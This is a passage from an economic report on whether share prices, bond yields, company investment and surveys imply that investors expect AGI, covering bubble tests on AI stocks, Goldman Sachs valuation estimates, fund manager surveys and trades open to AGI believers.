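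None of the scenarios matches what some AI companies say they expect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter calculate that this would take about three further jumps, one more than in their singularity scenario.

For the years after 2030, they set the yearly chance of further productivity jumps to match the 7% dividend growth they inferred from share prices. Each jump raises productivity by 169%, so a 4% chance gives average growth of 6.8% a year. If implied dividend growth is only 4.6%, the chance drops to 2.7%. They also treat the AI sector's growth as equal to the dividend growth of 500 companies, most of which are outside the sector.

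### Do companies invest rationally?

The calculation shows what managers must believe if they are investing sensibly, but those beliefs may be too optimistic. Wachter and Wachter cite the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s as an example, and accept that the AI boom doesn't yet show up in productivity data.

Companies may also build too much because each hopes to beat the others. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and find that the required rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This calculation doesn't really answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers has a reason to expand even if productivity doesn't rise. Dividing the spending by 1.5, the degree of overinvestment estimated in the Bank for International Settlements working paper,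 lowers m from 2.7 to 1.9.

Cautious managers may also build less than they should, and a company with little competition may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

High share prices also make it easier for companies to pay for data centres. If companies can build so much because investors are optimistic, the spending isn't independent evidence that the investors are right.

### How much investment would full automation justify?

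Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how much the world should spend on AI if AI can eventually do every kind of work. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment to make a typical household as well off as possible over time. Spending on AI buys computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks and raises output. The planner then reinvests some of the extra output in AI.

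*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that, under the model's standard settings, the best amount to spend on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes bringing full automation forward by even one year enormously valuable.

Potlogea and Ho then made the planner more cautious. When the planner ignored most of the benefits that research brings to others, the initial investment hardly changed. When they added a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, it fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. Two estimates from Goldman Sachs put actual AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion worldwide.

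Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. But GATE has no prices, interest rates or competing companies. Its planner counts the whole $50 trillion as a benefit, whereas a company that expected to capture 2% of it would count $1 trillion. The adjustment for research doesn't fix this, because it doesn't cover the gains that customers get from competition between AI companies.

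Other parts of the model are also hard to believe. It allows AI to replace people in physical jobs without robots, and it forecasts world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises against treating the model's numbers as precise predictions.

Still, a sixteenfold gap is large enough to be informative. If companies were confident of full automation within a few years and expected to keep much of the gain, they would probably be trying to spend far more than $1 trillion. Their spending suggests they expect AI to become a very large business but think full automation is unlikely, distant or not especially profitable for them.

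### Market value and AI's likely profits

In November 2025 Goldman Sachs compared the rise in AI shares with what the American economy might gain from AI. Its analysts estimated that the future income generative AI would bring to owners of capital had a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5–19 trillion. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that AI-related companies had already gained more than $19 trillion in market value since the launch of ChatGPT. Chip companies and private AI labs alone had gained more than $8 trillion.

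Goldman warned that investors may value each company as a winner when the companies can't all win, and may treat temporary profits as permanent. It wasn't assuming that AI would disappoint, and cited estimates that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, leaving GDP about 15% higher.

By July 2026 the gain in AI shares' market value had reached about $27 trillion, while the estimate of AI's benefits had grown only to about $9 trillion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). The ratio of gains to benefits had risen from 2.4 to 3. This ratio overstates the problem, because hyperscalers' large businesses outside AI also became more valuable. Goldman's analysts still thought closing the gap required "increasingly optimistic assumptions".

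Expected profits rose along with share prices in the first half of 2026, so the ratio of prices to expected profits didn't increase. Goldman therefore became less worried that investors were paying too much for each dollar of profit, and more worried about an "earnings bubble", in which the profits don't last. Much of the profit comes from selling equipment for the building boom. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Market Pulse* (2026) forecast that earnings would keep growing in 2027, but more slowly than in an exceptional 2026.

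In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI investment drops from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion a year, even though AI turns out to be as productive as companies expected. Investment drops because companies that have enough equipment only need to replace what wears out. Chipmakers could then lose more than half of their AI sales.

### Which companies' shares have gained

Comparing companies with each other removes some of these difficulties, because changes in interest rates or investors' general mood affect most shares at once and so partly cancel out in the comparison.

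Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how much of each company's work generative AI could affect. Of the 19,265 tasks they examined, 14% were directly exposed and another 22% indirectly exposed, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same name. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares of companies with highly exposed workforces outperformed those of companies with less exposed workforces by about 5%, or 0.44% a day in the paper's March 2024 version.

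The difference was larger among companies with a lot of data, and it was separate from any benefit of selling AI products. Companies' later hiring and profits suggested that AI was replacing some labour. Investors therefore seem to have begun to expect savings on wages almost immediately. However, the result depends on a single event, and other news in those two weeks could have affected it.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) built a weekly index of growth in actual AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. Their data came from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of global use. They measured how closely each company's shares moved with the index. Shares in the 20% of companies most closely linked to AI use went on to return 60.4 basis points a week more than shares in the 20%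 least closely linked.

That difference is about 37% a year. Part of it reflects the boom in chip shares, since it shrinks to 35.0 basis points after controlling for them. The difference was largest when advanced models came out, but it is still 34.3 basis points without those weeks.

Borri and colleagues consider two explanations for the extra return. It could compensate investors for the risk of holding shares that would suffer in an AI slump, or investors may have kept discovering that AI would help these companies more than expected. A difference of 37% a year is far more than investors usually demand for bearing risk, so surprise probably explains much of it. If so, share prices in early 2024 didn't fully reflect even the next two years of AI progress. But the sample covers only 28 months of a boom, and OpenRouter's customers probably include unusually many software developers.

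The two studies identify quite different companies. In the newer one, retailers were the most positively linked to AI use and health companies the most negatively. Companies did better if their workers mainly communicated and persuaded, and worse if their workers mainly analysed. Existing measures of which jobs AI could automate explain less than 2% of the differences between occupations. When AI can do a job, one company might cut its costs while another might lose customers, which is what investors feared when they sold software shares.

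These comparisons provide little evidence about whether investors expect AGI. If investors expected AGI to raise every company's profits by the same proportion, all shares would rise together and the studies would find no difference.

### When Nvidia's chief executive declared AGI

On Sunday 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. When American markets reopened on Tuesday, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose by 2%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose by 15%. Nvidia's shares had also fallen, by 0.3%, when Huang made a similar claim in March (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

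Roytburg suggests that investors either didn't believe Huang or had already priced in AGI. Disbelief is much more likely, since confirmation of AGI would have moved prices sharply unless investors had been almost certain of it beforehand. They also had good reasons to doubt Huang, because he sells the chips that AI runs on and because Astra hadn't created a $1 billion company, which was how he had defined AGI in March.

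The other share moves probably had more to do with competition. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained, and that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year.

A more convincing announcement might not have raised Nvidia's shares either, since, as Halperin told Roytburg, faster growth would also raise interest rates.

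### Large profits or AGI?

Share prices and company spending fit the view that AI will bring its builders and suppliers very large profits. They are also consistent with a modest chance of AGI, but can be explained without one.

Goldman's numbers show why it is hard to tell these beliefs apart. Suppose AI-related companies would gain $9 trillion in value from ordinary AI and $100 trillion from AGI. If investors gave AGI a 20% chance, they would add about $27 trillion to the companies' value, which matches the actual gain. But they would add the same amount if they ruled out AGI and expected the companies to capture three times as much of the benefit as Goldman assumed. If $10 trillion of the actual gain came from the companies' other businesses, the implied chance of AGI would be only 9%.

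The price could also be high for reasons unrelated to either belief. Investors may be accepting a lower return for taking risk, or buying AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, as Chen argues. They may also be overpaying, which researchers have tried to check with statistical bubble tests.

Bond yields help a little in interpreting share prices. If dividends grew by 6.6% a year because the whole economy was growing that fast, the simple formula with γ at 1 and impatience at 1% would put the real interest rate at 7.6%, but the actual long-term rate in May was 2.7%. Both markets are easier to explain if investors expect listed companies to take a larger share of an economy that grows at a fairly normal rate.

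This comparison isn't decisive, because growth that arrives in rare, unpredictable jumps has a much weaker effect on interest rates. Wachter and Wachter calculate that even if AI came to make up the entire economy, the safe rate might rise by only half a percentage point, while the risk premium rose by about three points. Investors could therefore expect AI to transform the economy while bond yields barely rose. But even after that rise, the risk premium in this calculation is only about 3.5%, well below the 5% they used to infer rapid growth from share prices.

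## Statistical tests for a bubble in AI shares

Judging whether AI shares are overpriced normally requires forecasting AI profits, which nobody can do with much confidence. Statistical bubble tests avoid the forecast by examining how the price moves over time. Investors who knowingly pay more for a share than its future payments are worth must expect the excess to grow as fast as the return they require. If they require 7% a year, an excess of $10 must grow to about $20 in ten years and $39 in twenty. The excess makes up more and more of the price, so the price accelerates. Bubbles driven by enthusiasm can accelerate too, because rising prices attract buyers.

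### Searching a price history for explosive stretches

The best-known test comes from the econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, who published it in 2015. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies it to house prices around the world. The test uses this regression:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + γ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + γₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + uₜ

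Here yₜ is usually the logarithm of the price in month t, Δyₜ is its change since the previous month, and uₜ is unpredictable news. The γ terms allow for momentum that lasts a few months. The null hypothesis is that β is zero and the price wanders at random, regardless of its level. If β is positive, the price grows explosively. With a β of 0.05, the log price's expected rise each month is 5% of its height above some base level. The share is therefore expected to rise by about 0.5% in a month when its log price is 0.1 above the base, and by about 2% when it is 0.4 above.

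A single regression on the whole history could miss a bubble, because the crash offsets the rise. The test therefore searches many stretches of the data:

1. Choose an end month and run the regression on every window that ends then, from the shortest allowed to the longest. For each window, divide the estimate of β by its standard error, and keep the largest result.
2. Repeat this for every end month, which gives one number per month.
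3. Simulate thousands of random walks without bubbles and put them through the same search. The critical value is the level that the highest monthly number exceeds in only 5% of them.
4. If the highest number in the real data exceeds the critical value, reject the null hypothesis. An explosive episode starts in the month when the numbers first rise above the critical value for that month, and ends when they fall back below it.

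The shortest window is a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the data, where T is the number of months. With 372 months of data, the shortest window is 38 months and the search requires about 56,000 regressions. Some of these windows will look explosive by chance, so the simulations have to include the same search.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq index from 1975 to 2005. The highest test statistic was 2.199, just above the critical value of 2.175, even though the data included the dot-com boom. The test detected explosive growth in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000.

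In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (2025), Basele, Phillips and Shi applied the test to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). They found bubbles in the index and in every company except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), reports "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of the seven. But when Chen and colleagues ran the test on monthly Nasdaq data from 1975 to 2025, they found no explosive growth in the AI years. The test's results can evidently differ depending on how researchers prepare the data.

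### False alarms when volatility changes

The simulated random walks usually have constant volatility, but real shares go through calm and turbulent periods. A share that typically moves 1% a day will typically move about 8% over 60 trading days by chance alone. If its volatility triples, the typical move is 23%. A researcher using critical values based on constant volatility can mistake a lucky run in a turbulent period for explosive growth.

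Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, try to correct for this. They adapt a 2011 version of the test by Phillips and two colleagues, in which every window begins with the first observation, and look for only one bubble per share. Their statistic is the number of days of data, n, multiplied by the estimate of β. To see how large it can get by chance, they simulate random walks whose volatility drifts over time. They set the threshold at the level that only 10% of the results exceed, which is roughly ln(n)/10, or 0.69 for 1,000 days. They count a bubble as having started only if the statistic stays above the threshold for two calendar months.

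The test uses a different threshold for the end of a bubble than for its start, because the statistic behaves differently after prices have grown explosively. The end threshold comes from simulated bubbles of varying length and strength, and is approximately ln(n)/2.

These are the main episodes they found:

| Company | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
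| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | September 2025 | Continuing when the data ended in 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Continuing when the data ended in 2026 |
| Micron (memory chips) | October 2025 | Continuing when the data ended in 2026 |

Nvidia's dates are uncertain because one of the paper's charts puts the episode between January and August 2024. Meta, Palantir, Broadcom and ASML had shorter episodes. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had no lasting episode, and neither did the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2026.

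For 2022–2026, the uncorrected 2011 test classed 11 of 12 companies as explosive, while the corrected test classed six as explosive: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. For 2018–2020, the uncorrected test flagged 10 of 11 companies and the corrected test flagged only Tesla. The uncorrected test also dated an Nvidia bubble to June–November 2023, when volatility was high, but Sarkar and Wells consider this a false alarm.

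Sarkar and Wells are probably right that a test which flags nearly every company in every period is of little use. But their starting threshold depends only on the number of days, not on how volatile a share has been. They put the 2011 threshold at about 0.02 for 1,000 days, so theirs is much higher for calm shares as well as turbulent ones. This may explain much of the difference.

The end dates are less reliable than the start dates. For samples of 500 and 550 days, the simulations gave ending thresholds below zero, but the formula gives about 3.1. The corrected test can also miss bubbles. In simulations where a bubble began halfway through the data, the corrected test identified the start about 65% of the time, compared with about 55% for the 2011 test.

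The evidence is mostly weak even for the companies that the corrected test flagged. Over 2022–2026 as a whole, only Micron's 95% confidence interval lies entirely in the explosive range. For most of the others, the data are also consistent with a random walk.

### Why an explosive price may be correct

Suppose investors learn that a company's AI business will pay $100 in ten years and nothing before then. At a discount rate of 7%, the payment is worth about $51 now, $54 in a year, and $93 a year before it arrives. If the company's other business is worth a steady $50, the share price rises by 3.5% in the first year and 4.6% in the tenth. The price grows faster each year even though it is correct throughout. A bubble that started at $51 and grew at 7% a year, with no $100 payment at the end, would produce the same prices for ten years, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from prices alone.

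This is a form of the joint-hypothesis problem, because the test assumes that a fair price follows a random walk. Chen and colleagues measured how often that assumption causes false alarms by simulating markets without bubbles, in which a new technology temporarily raises dividend growth. The test should have given false alarms in 5% of the simulations, but it gave them in 93% when they used log prices with the trend removed, and in 100% when they used price-dividend ratios. The rate depended heavily on the set-up. In other simulations with price-dividend ratios, it was 10.4%, or 29.0% when investors gradually learned about the technology.

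Chen and colleagues estimated how the Nasdaq moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology between 2006 and 2019. They used this relationship to predict the index for 2020–2025, then tested whether the gap between actual and predicted prices grew explosively. It did not, and the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the prediction. For the dot-com boom, a similar adjustment for these factors left a weak signal of a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, which disappeared when they estimated the relationship over slightly different years.

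The AI result is less reassuring than it sounds. The unadjusted test also found no explosive behaviour in the Nasdaq during the AI years, so the adjustment for IT investment had none to explain. IT investment also includes spending on data centres, and in the fitted relationship, 10% more IT investment goes with a Nasdaq about 23% higher. If a bubble pays for data centres, that spending raises the predicted price and hides the bubble.

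Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a positive result from the adjusted test as stronger evidence than a negative one. They also found no explosive growth when they left IT investment out of the adjustment. This partly addresses the problem, though a boom could also raise productivity and patenting. When they instead added broader economic and financial measures, the result was weakly positive.

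For individual companies, adjusting for revenue and research spending per share removed the bubble signals for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, but Tesla's remained and Apple gained one. Nvidia's share price may therefore have grown explosively because its revenue did. But the adjustment would miss the "earnings bubble" that worries Goldman Sachs, because it treats temporary revenue the same as lasting revenue.

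The table shows which tests found explosive prices. Basele and colleagues cover December 2022 to January 2025, and Sarkar and Wells cover 2022 to 2026. Chen and colleagues include earlier years and find a long explosive period for Tesla in 2020 and 2021.

| | Basele and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, standard | Chen and colleagues, adjusted | Sarkar and Wells, 2011 test | Sarkar and Wells, corrected |
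|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Apple | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The tests give conflicting results for each of the seven companies. The evidence for explosive prices is strongest for Nvidia and Alphabet, but the growth of their businesses could explain those prices.

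### Combining several methods

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that no single test can settle whether AI shares are in a bubble. They propose checking how exposed a company is to AI, what its expected cash flows are worth, how its share price has moved, how much hype surrounds it, and whether AI spending can pay for itself. They run none of these tests, so their verdict is a judgement based on other people's evidence.

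For price movements, they suggest adding a curve known as the log-periodic power law to the explosive-price tests:

ln p(t) = A + B(t꜀ − t)ᵐ + C(t꜀ − t)ᵐ cos(ω ln(t꜀ − t) − φ)

The curve describes a price p that rises faster and faster towards a critical date t꜀, with increasingly frequent swings. It has seven unknowns, so quite different curves can fit the same prices, and Wang and Chen warn of false positives.

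A payback test compares a year's AI revenue with the sum of that year's depreciation, running costs and the return that investors require. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and investors require 10%. It needs revenue of $4 billion a year if it lasts five years, or $5.3 billion if it lasts three. If it brings in $4.5 billion a year, it passes only if its chips don't go out of date too quickly.

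Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They are most concerned about highly valued private AI labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They consider the largest infrastructure suppliers better supported, citing Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter.

These methods can easily give different results for the same company. A chipmaker with soaring sales could fail an explosive-price test but look fairly valued on its expected cash flows, while its customers' data centres fail the payback test. Wang and Chen's verdict also fits poorly with Sarkar and Wells's results, since four of the six companies that the corrected test flagged for 2022–2026 make or design chips. Explosive-price tests cannot check the areas that worry Wang and Chen most, because private labs and data-centre projects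 have no daily share price.

### What followed earlier price rises

A simpler approach is to count how often crashes followed large price rises. Greenwood and colleagues found that American industries whose share prices had doubled in two years went on to crash in 53% of cases, compared with a usual rate of 14%. In other countries, 53 of 107 such price rises ended in a crash, compared with a usual rate of 24%.

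The 21 American industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the next two years, and the other 19 gained an average of 46%. Only 18% of the 40 went on to beat safe investments by at least 40 percentage points.

Crashes were more likely when volatility had risen, companies had issued many new shares, newer companies had outperformed older ones, and the price rise had accelerated. These signs also helped to predict low returns. Sales growth did not help to predict which American industries would crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. This weakens the common argument that AI shares are safe because AI companies' revenue is growing quickly.

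These odds apply to whole industries, not to Nvidia or any other single share. The 80% crash rate after the largest price rises is based on only 15 cases.

### What a regulator can learn

A financial regulator cares less about average returns than about whether banks and other lenders could survive a crash. If the chance of a crash rises from 14% to 53%, it makes sense to check how much those lenders have lent to the industry, even if its share prices turn out to be justified. In the two years after the price rises that ended in a crash, the wider American market also tended to do badly, returning 24 percentage points less than safe investments.

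Chen and colleagues suggest that regulators run the standard test alongside one that adjusts for technology. If both tests indicate a bubble, there is more likely to be one. If only the standard test does, growing profits may explain the price, and regulators can examine whether those profits will last.

Neither test helps much with timing. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. Chen and colleagues' test gave a brief signal in May 1996 and then no other until November 1999. A regulator who acted in April 1995 might have held back years of useful investment, while one who waited until November 1999 would have had four months to act before the peak.

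If the tests find no bubble, that doesn't mean prices are safe either, because the tests detect accelerating prices rather than overpricing. If a share rose to twice what it was worth and stayed there, the tests would eventually stop signalling a bubble, but its owners would still lose half their money if the price fell back to what the share was worth.

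## What investors and forecasters say, and whether dissenters can profit

Surveys show what investors believe more directly than prices do. Through 2026 many fund managers worried about an AI bubble while holding more technology shares than usual. Economists expect large advances in AI but only slightly faster growth, whereas some AI forecasters expect growth that market prices imply is very unlikely. Those forecasters could bet against the market, so their failure to move prices might be evidence that they are wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how much such bets cost.

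### What fund managers say

Bank of America surveys about 160 to 200 fund managers each month. In November 2025, 53% of them said AI shares were already in a bubble, according to Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*. Fortune (2025) reported that managers also said, for the first time in two decades, that companies were investing too much. About 35% held that view in February 2026, according to The Wealth Advisor (2026), and a record 38% did in November. Al Bayan's *أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا منذ 20 عاماً* (2026) describes the November figure as net, meaning the share who think companies invest too much minus the share who think they invest too little.

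The November 2026 survey covered 169 investors with $461 billion under management. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Yet just 3% predicted a recession.

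The survey also asks managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. The 2026 figures come from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's reports on the June and August surveys, Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026).

| Survey (2026) | Named an AI bubble | Main rival risk |
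|---|---|---|
| April | 5% | Geopolitical conflict, 44% |
| June | 28% | Second wave of inflation, 34% |
| August | 32% | Disorderly rise in bond yields, 27% |
| October | 23% | Disorderly rise in bond yields, 31–33% |
| November | 34% | Credit event at a hyperscaler, 31% |

Each manager can name only one risk, so the first column doesn't measure how likely managers think a crash is. The share was 45% in November 2025, and its fall to 5% in April probably has more to do with geopolitics than with AI. With about 165 respondents, chance alone can also move such a figure by around seven points.

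Fund managers favor technology shares even though many expect an AI bubble. In October, 45% of 161 respondents expected one in 2027 and 42% did not, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. In the same survey, the share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points, the widest margin since August 2020. Holding these shares can be reasonable even for a manager who expects a crash, since prices can keep rising for months beforehand, and a manager who sells early can lag behind rivals and lose clients.

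By November the margin had dropped to 12 points, the largest monthly fall since June 2006. But technology shares had already been falling for weeks, so the survey gave little warning.

The answers also depend on the question. In June, only 9% of managers thought share prices fully reflected AI's benefits, although 28% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk. None of these questions is about AGI. A manager might fear a bubble because they expect AI to disappoint, or because they expect it to succeed but its profits to go to other companies.

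### What economists and AI researchers expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. This scenario requires more than this report's definition of AGI because it includes physical work.

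In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even assuming it happened, their median forecast for American economic growth was only 3.5% a year. Without assuming any scenario, every group's median forecast was 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Economists who expected little change cited slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, and an ageing population.

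Forecasts for the rapid scenario were very uncertain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for yearly growth in 2050. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive.

One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate the economy would become about 260 times larger in twenty years, whereas growth of 3.5% a year would double it.

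Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also differ greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey a year before. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

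The review's explanation for the later date is that full automation also requires economic deployment. However, both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption, so the wording probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap. The researchers answered in 2023, and their views may have changed a good deal since.

### How far the forecasts are from market prices

We can roughly translate these forecasts into bond yields. If AGI brought explosive growth or extinction, each percentage point of yearly probability would add about one point to the 30-year real yield, as in Chow and colleagues' calculation. A 50% chance by 2047 works out to about 3.2% a year. For the economists' forecasts, the table uses the simple growth formula with γ = 1.

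| Belief | Points added to the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction by 2036 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2047 | About 3 |
| 50% chance by 2116 | About 0.8 |
| Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% | 0.5 |

The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.7 percentage points, from all causes, between January 2023 and November 2026. That rise fits the economists' forecast much better than a widespread belief in explosive growth by 2036. The researchers' date of 2047 is harder to compare with yields, because the researchers were asked about machines' abilities, not about growth. Someone could expect AGI in 2030, followed by growth of 3.5%, and still think bonds are priced correctly.

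Share prices differ from the economists' forecast in the other direction, implying lasting growth of 3.1–6.6% a year in payments to shareholders. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year, profits would have to take a rising share of it. Economists expect something like this in the rapid scenario, with a median forecast that the richest 10% of Americans will hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050.

### Trades for someone who expects AGI soon

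People usually defend market prices by arguing that anyone who spotted a mispricing would trade until it disappeared. Chow and colleagues estimated that if long-term interest rates were three percentage points too low, investors could gain at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. They suggested two ways to profit.

One way for dissenters to profit is to borrow. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year, a $10 loan at zero interest has an expected repayment of only $5. This works even if other investors never change their minds. But someone who borrows $100,000 at 7% and repays nothing for twenty years will owe $387,000 if the world survives. Households also can't borrow at the government's rate, and few lenders offer them long loans without a house as security.

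The other is to short long-term bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Chow and colleagues calculate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long inflation-linked bonds by 60%. Their shortcut overstates the loss from a large rise. For example, a single payment due in twenty years would lose about 44% of its value if its yield rose from 1.5% to 4.5%.

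A short seller also has to pay borrowing fees for as long as the position is open. In early 2023, an investor who looked into shorting that bond fund found that borrowing its shares cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. If twenty-year real yields then rose as much as thirty-year ones, from 1.5% to 3.2%, the payment in the example would have lost about 28% of its value, but fees of 5% a year would have used up about 19 points of the short seller's gain.

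Some funds short bonds for their customers and triple each day's result. They lose money when prices fluctuate but end where they started. If bond prices rise 1% one day and return to their starting point the next, and this pattern repeats all year, such a fund loses about 14% before interest on its cash.

Shares in chip and power companies have no expiry date, so an investor who buys them without borrowing can wait. The investor can still lose money if AGI arrives but other companies get the profits, or if the shares were too expensive to begin with.

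A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a three-year option to buy it at $300 costs $4. If AGI arrives in year two and lifts the share to $500, the option is worth at least $200, fifty times its cost. If AGI arrives in year four, the option has expired worthless. The buyer can't lose more than $4 on each option, but has to pay for a new one every time the last expires to keep the bet going. Options on single shares rarely last much longer than three years.

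### Why knowing better may not be enough

Economists call the obstacles to correcting a wrong price "limits to arbitrage", and one of them is time. A 28% return is excellent if it takes one year, but over ten years it amounts to about 2.5% a year, which may not cover the trade's costs. A fund's clients are also likely to withdraw their money long before then.

Borrowing makes the problem worse. Suppose a fund buys $4 of shares with $1 of its clients' money and $3 of loans. If the shares fall by 17%, the clients have 32 cents left. The bank may then issue a margin call, a demand for more collateral. If the fund has no spare cash and must return to its original borrowing ratio, it has to sell 61% of its shares. It then gains much less from a recovery, even if its forecast was right.

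The payoff may also arrive when it is of little use. Suppose AGI makes people eight times richer and γ is 1, so an extra dollar is worth only an eighth as much to them. Someone who gives AGI an even chance should refuse a small bet that pays $300 if it arrives and costs $100 if it doesn't, because the $300 would be worth as much as $37.50 today. The bet would have to pay more than $800 to be worth taking, and no payout would be large enough if AGI killed everyone.

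Bets on interest rates can pay off before AGI arrives, once other investors start to expect it. Chow and colleagues concede that this might never happen if catastrophe came overnight, but they argue that anyone relying on this objection must expect a very sudden arrival and also have a low opinion of markets.

Investors who expect AGI may also be too few to move prices. Situational Awareness, a fund built around that expectation, had more than $20 billion at its height. That is about 0.1% of the roughly $17 trillion of US government bonds that private investors held when Chow and colleagues made their estimate. Larger investors could correct the price only if they had considered the prospect of AGI and wanted to take the risk.

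The argument that someone would already have traded on AGI if it were coming is strongest when AGI would raise profits or yields gradually over the next few years, because traders could collect their gains while money still mattered to them. It is weak evidence against sudden extinction or sudden abundance.

### Betting on a crash

An investor who expects AI shares to crash can short them, but the timing is just as difficult. Suppose a trader with $100 shorts $100 of shares, which then rise by 30%. The trader now has $70 and a short position worth $130, and buys back $60 of the shares to reduce the position to $70. If the price then falls by 40%, the trader gains $28 and ends with $98, a loss of $2 even though the shares finish 22% below their starting price.

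A put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, avoids this danger but expires. Puts pay out during crashes, when other investments lose money, so many investors want them as insurance and they tend to be expensive. This is the reverse of the believer's problem, because a dollar won in a crash is worth more than usual.

Sceptics' clients can also lose patience. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, which had avoided most technology shares, announced in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, that it was closing. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, disclosed put options on Nvidia and Palantir in November 2025 and was closing his fund to outside investors at about the same time. Such disclosures cover a fund's holdings on a single date, so readers can't tell from them what it eventually made or lost.

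### A fund built on AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay in 2024 arguing that AGI could arrive much sooner than most people expected. He then founded an investment fund, Situational Awareness. It began with about $225 million and bought shares in data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fund reportedly used four-to-one leverage.

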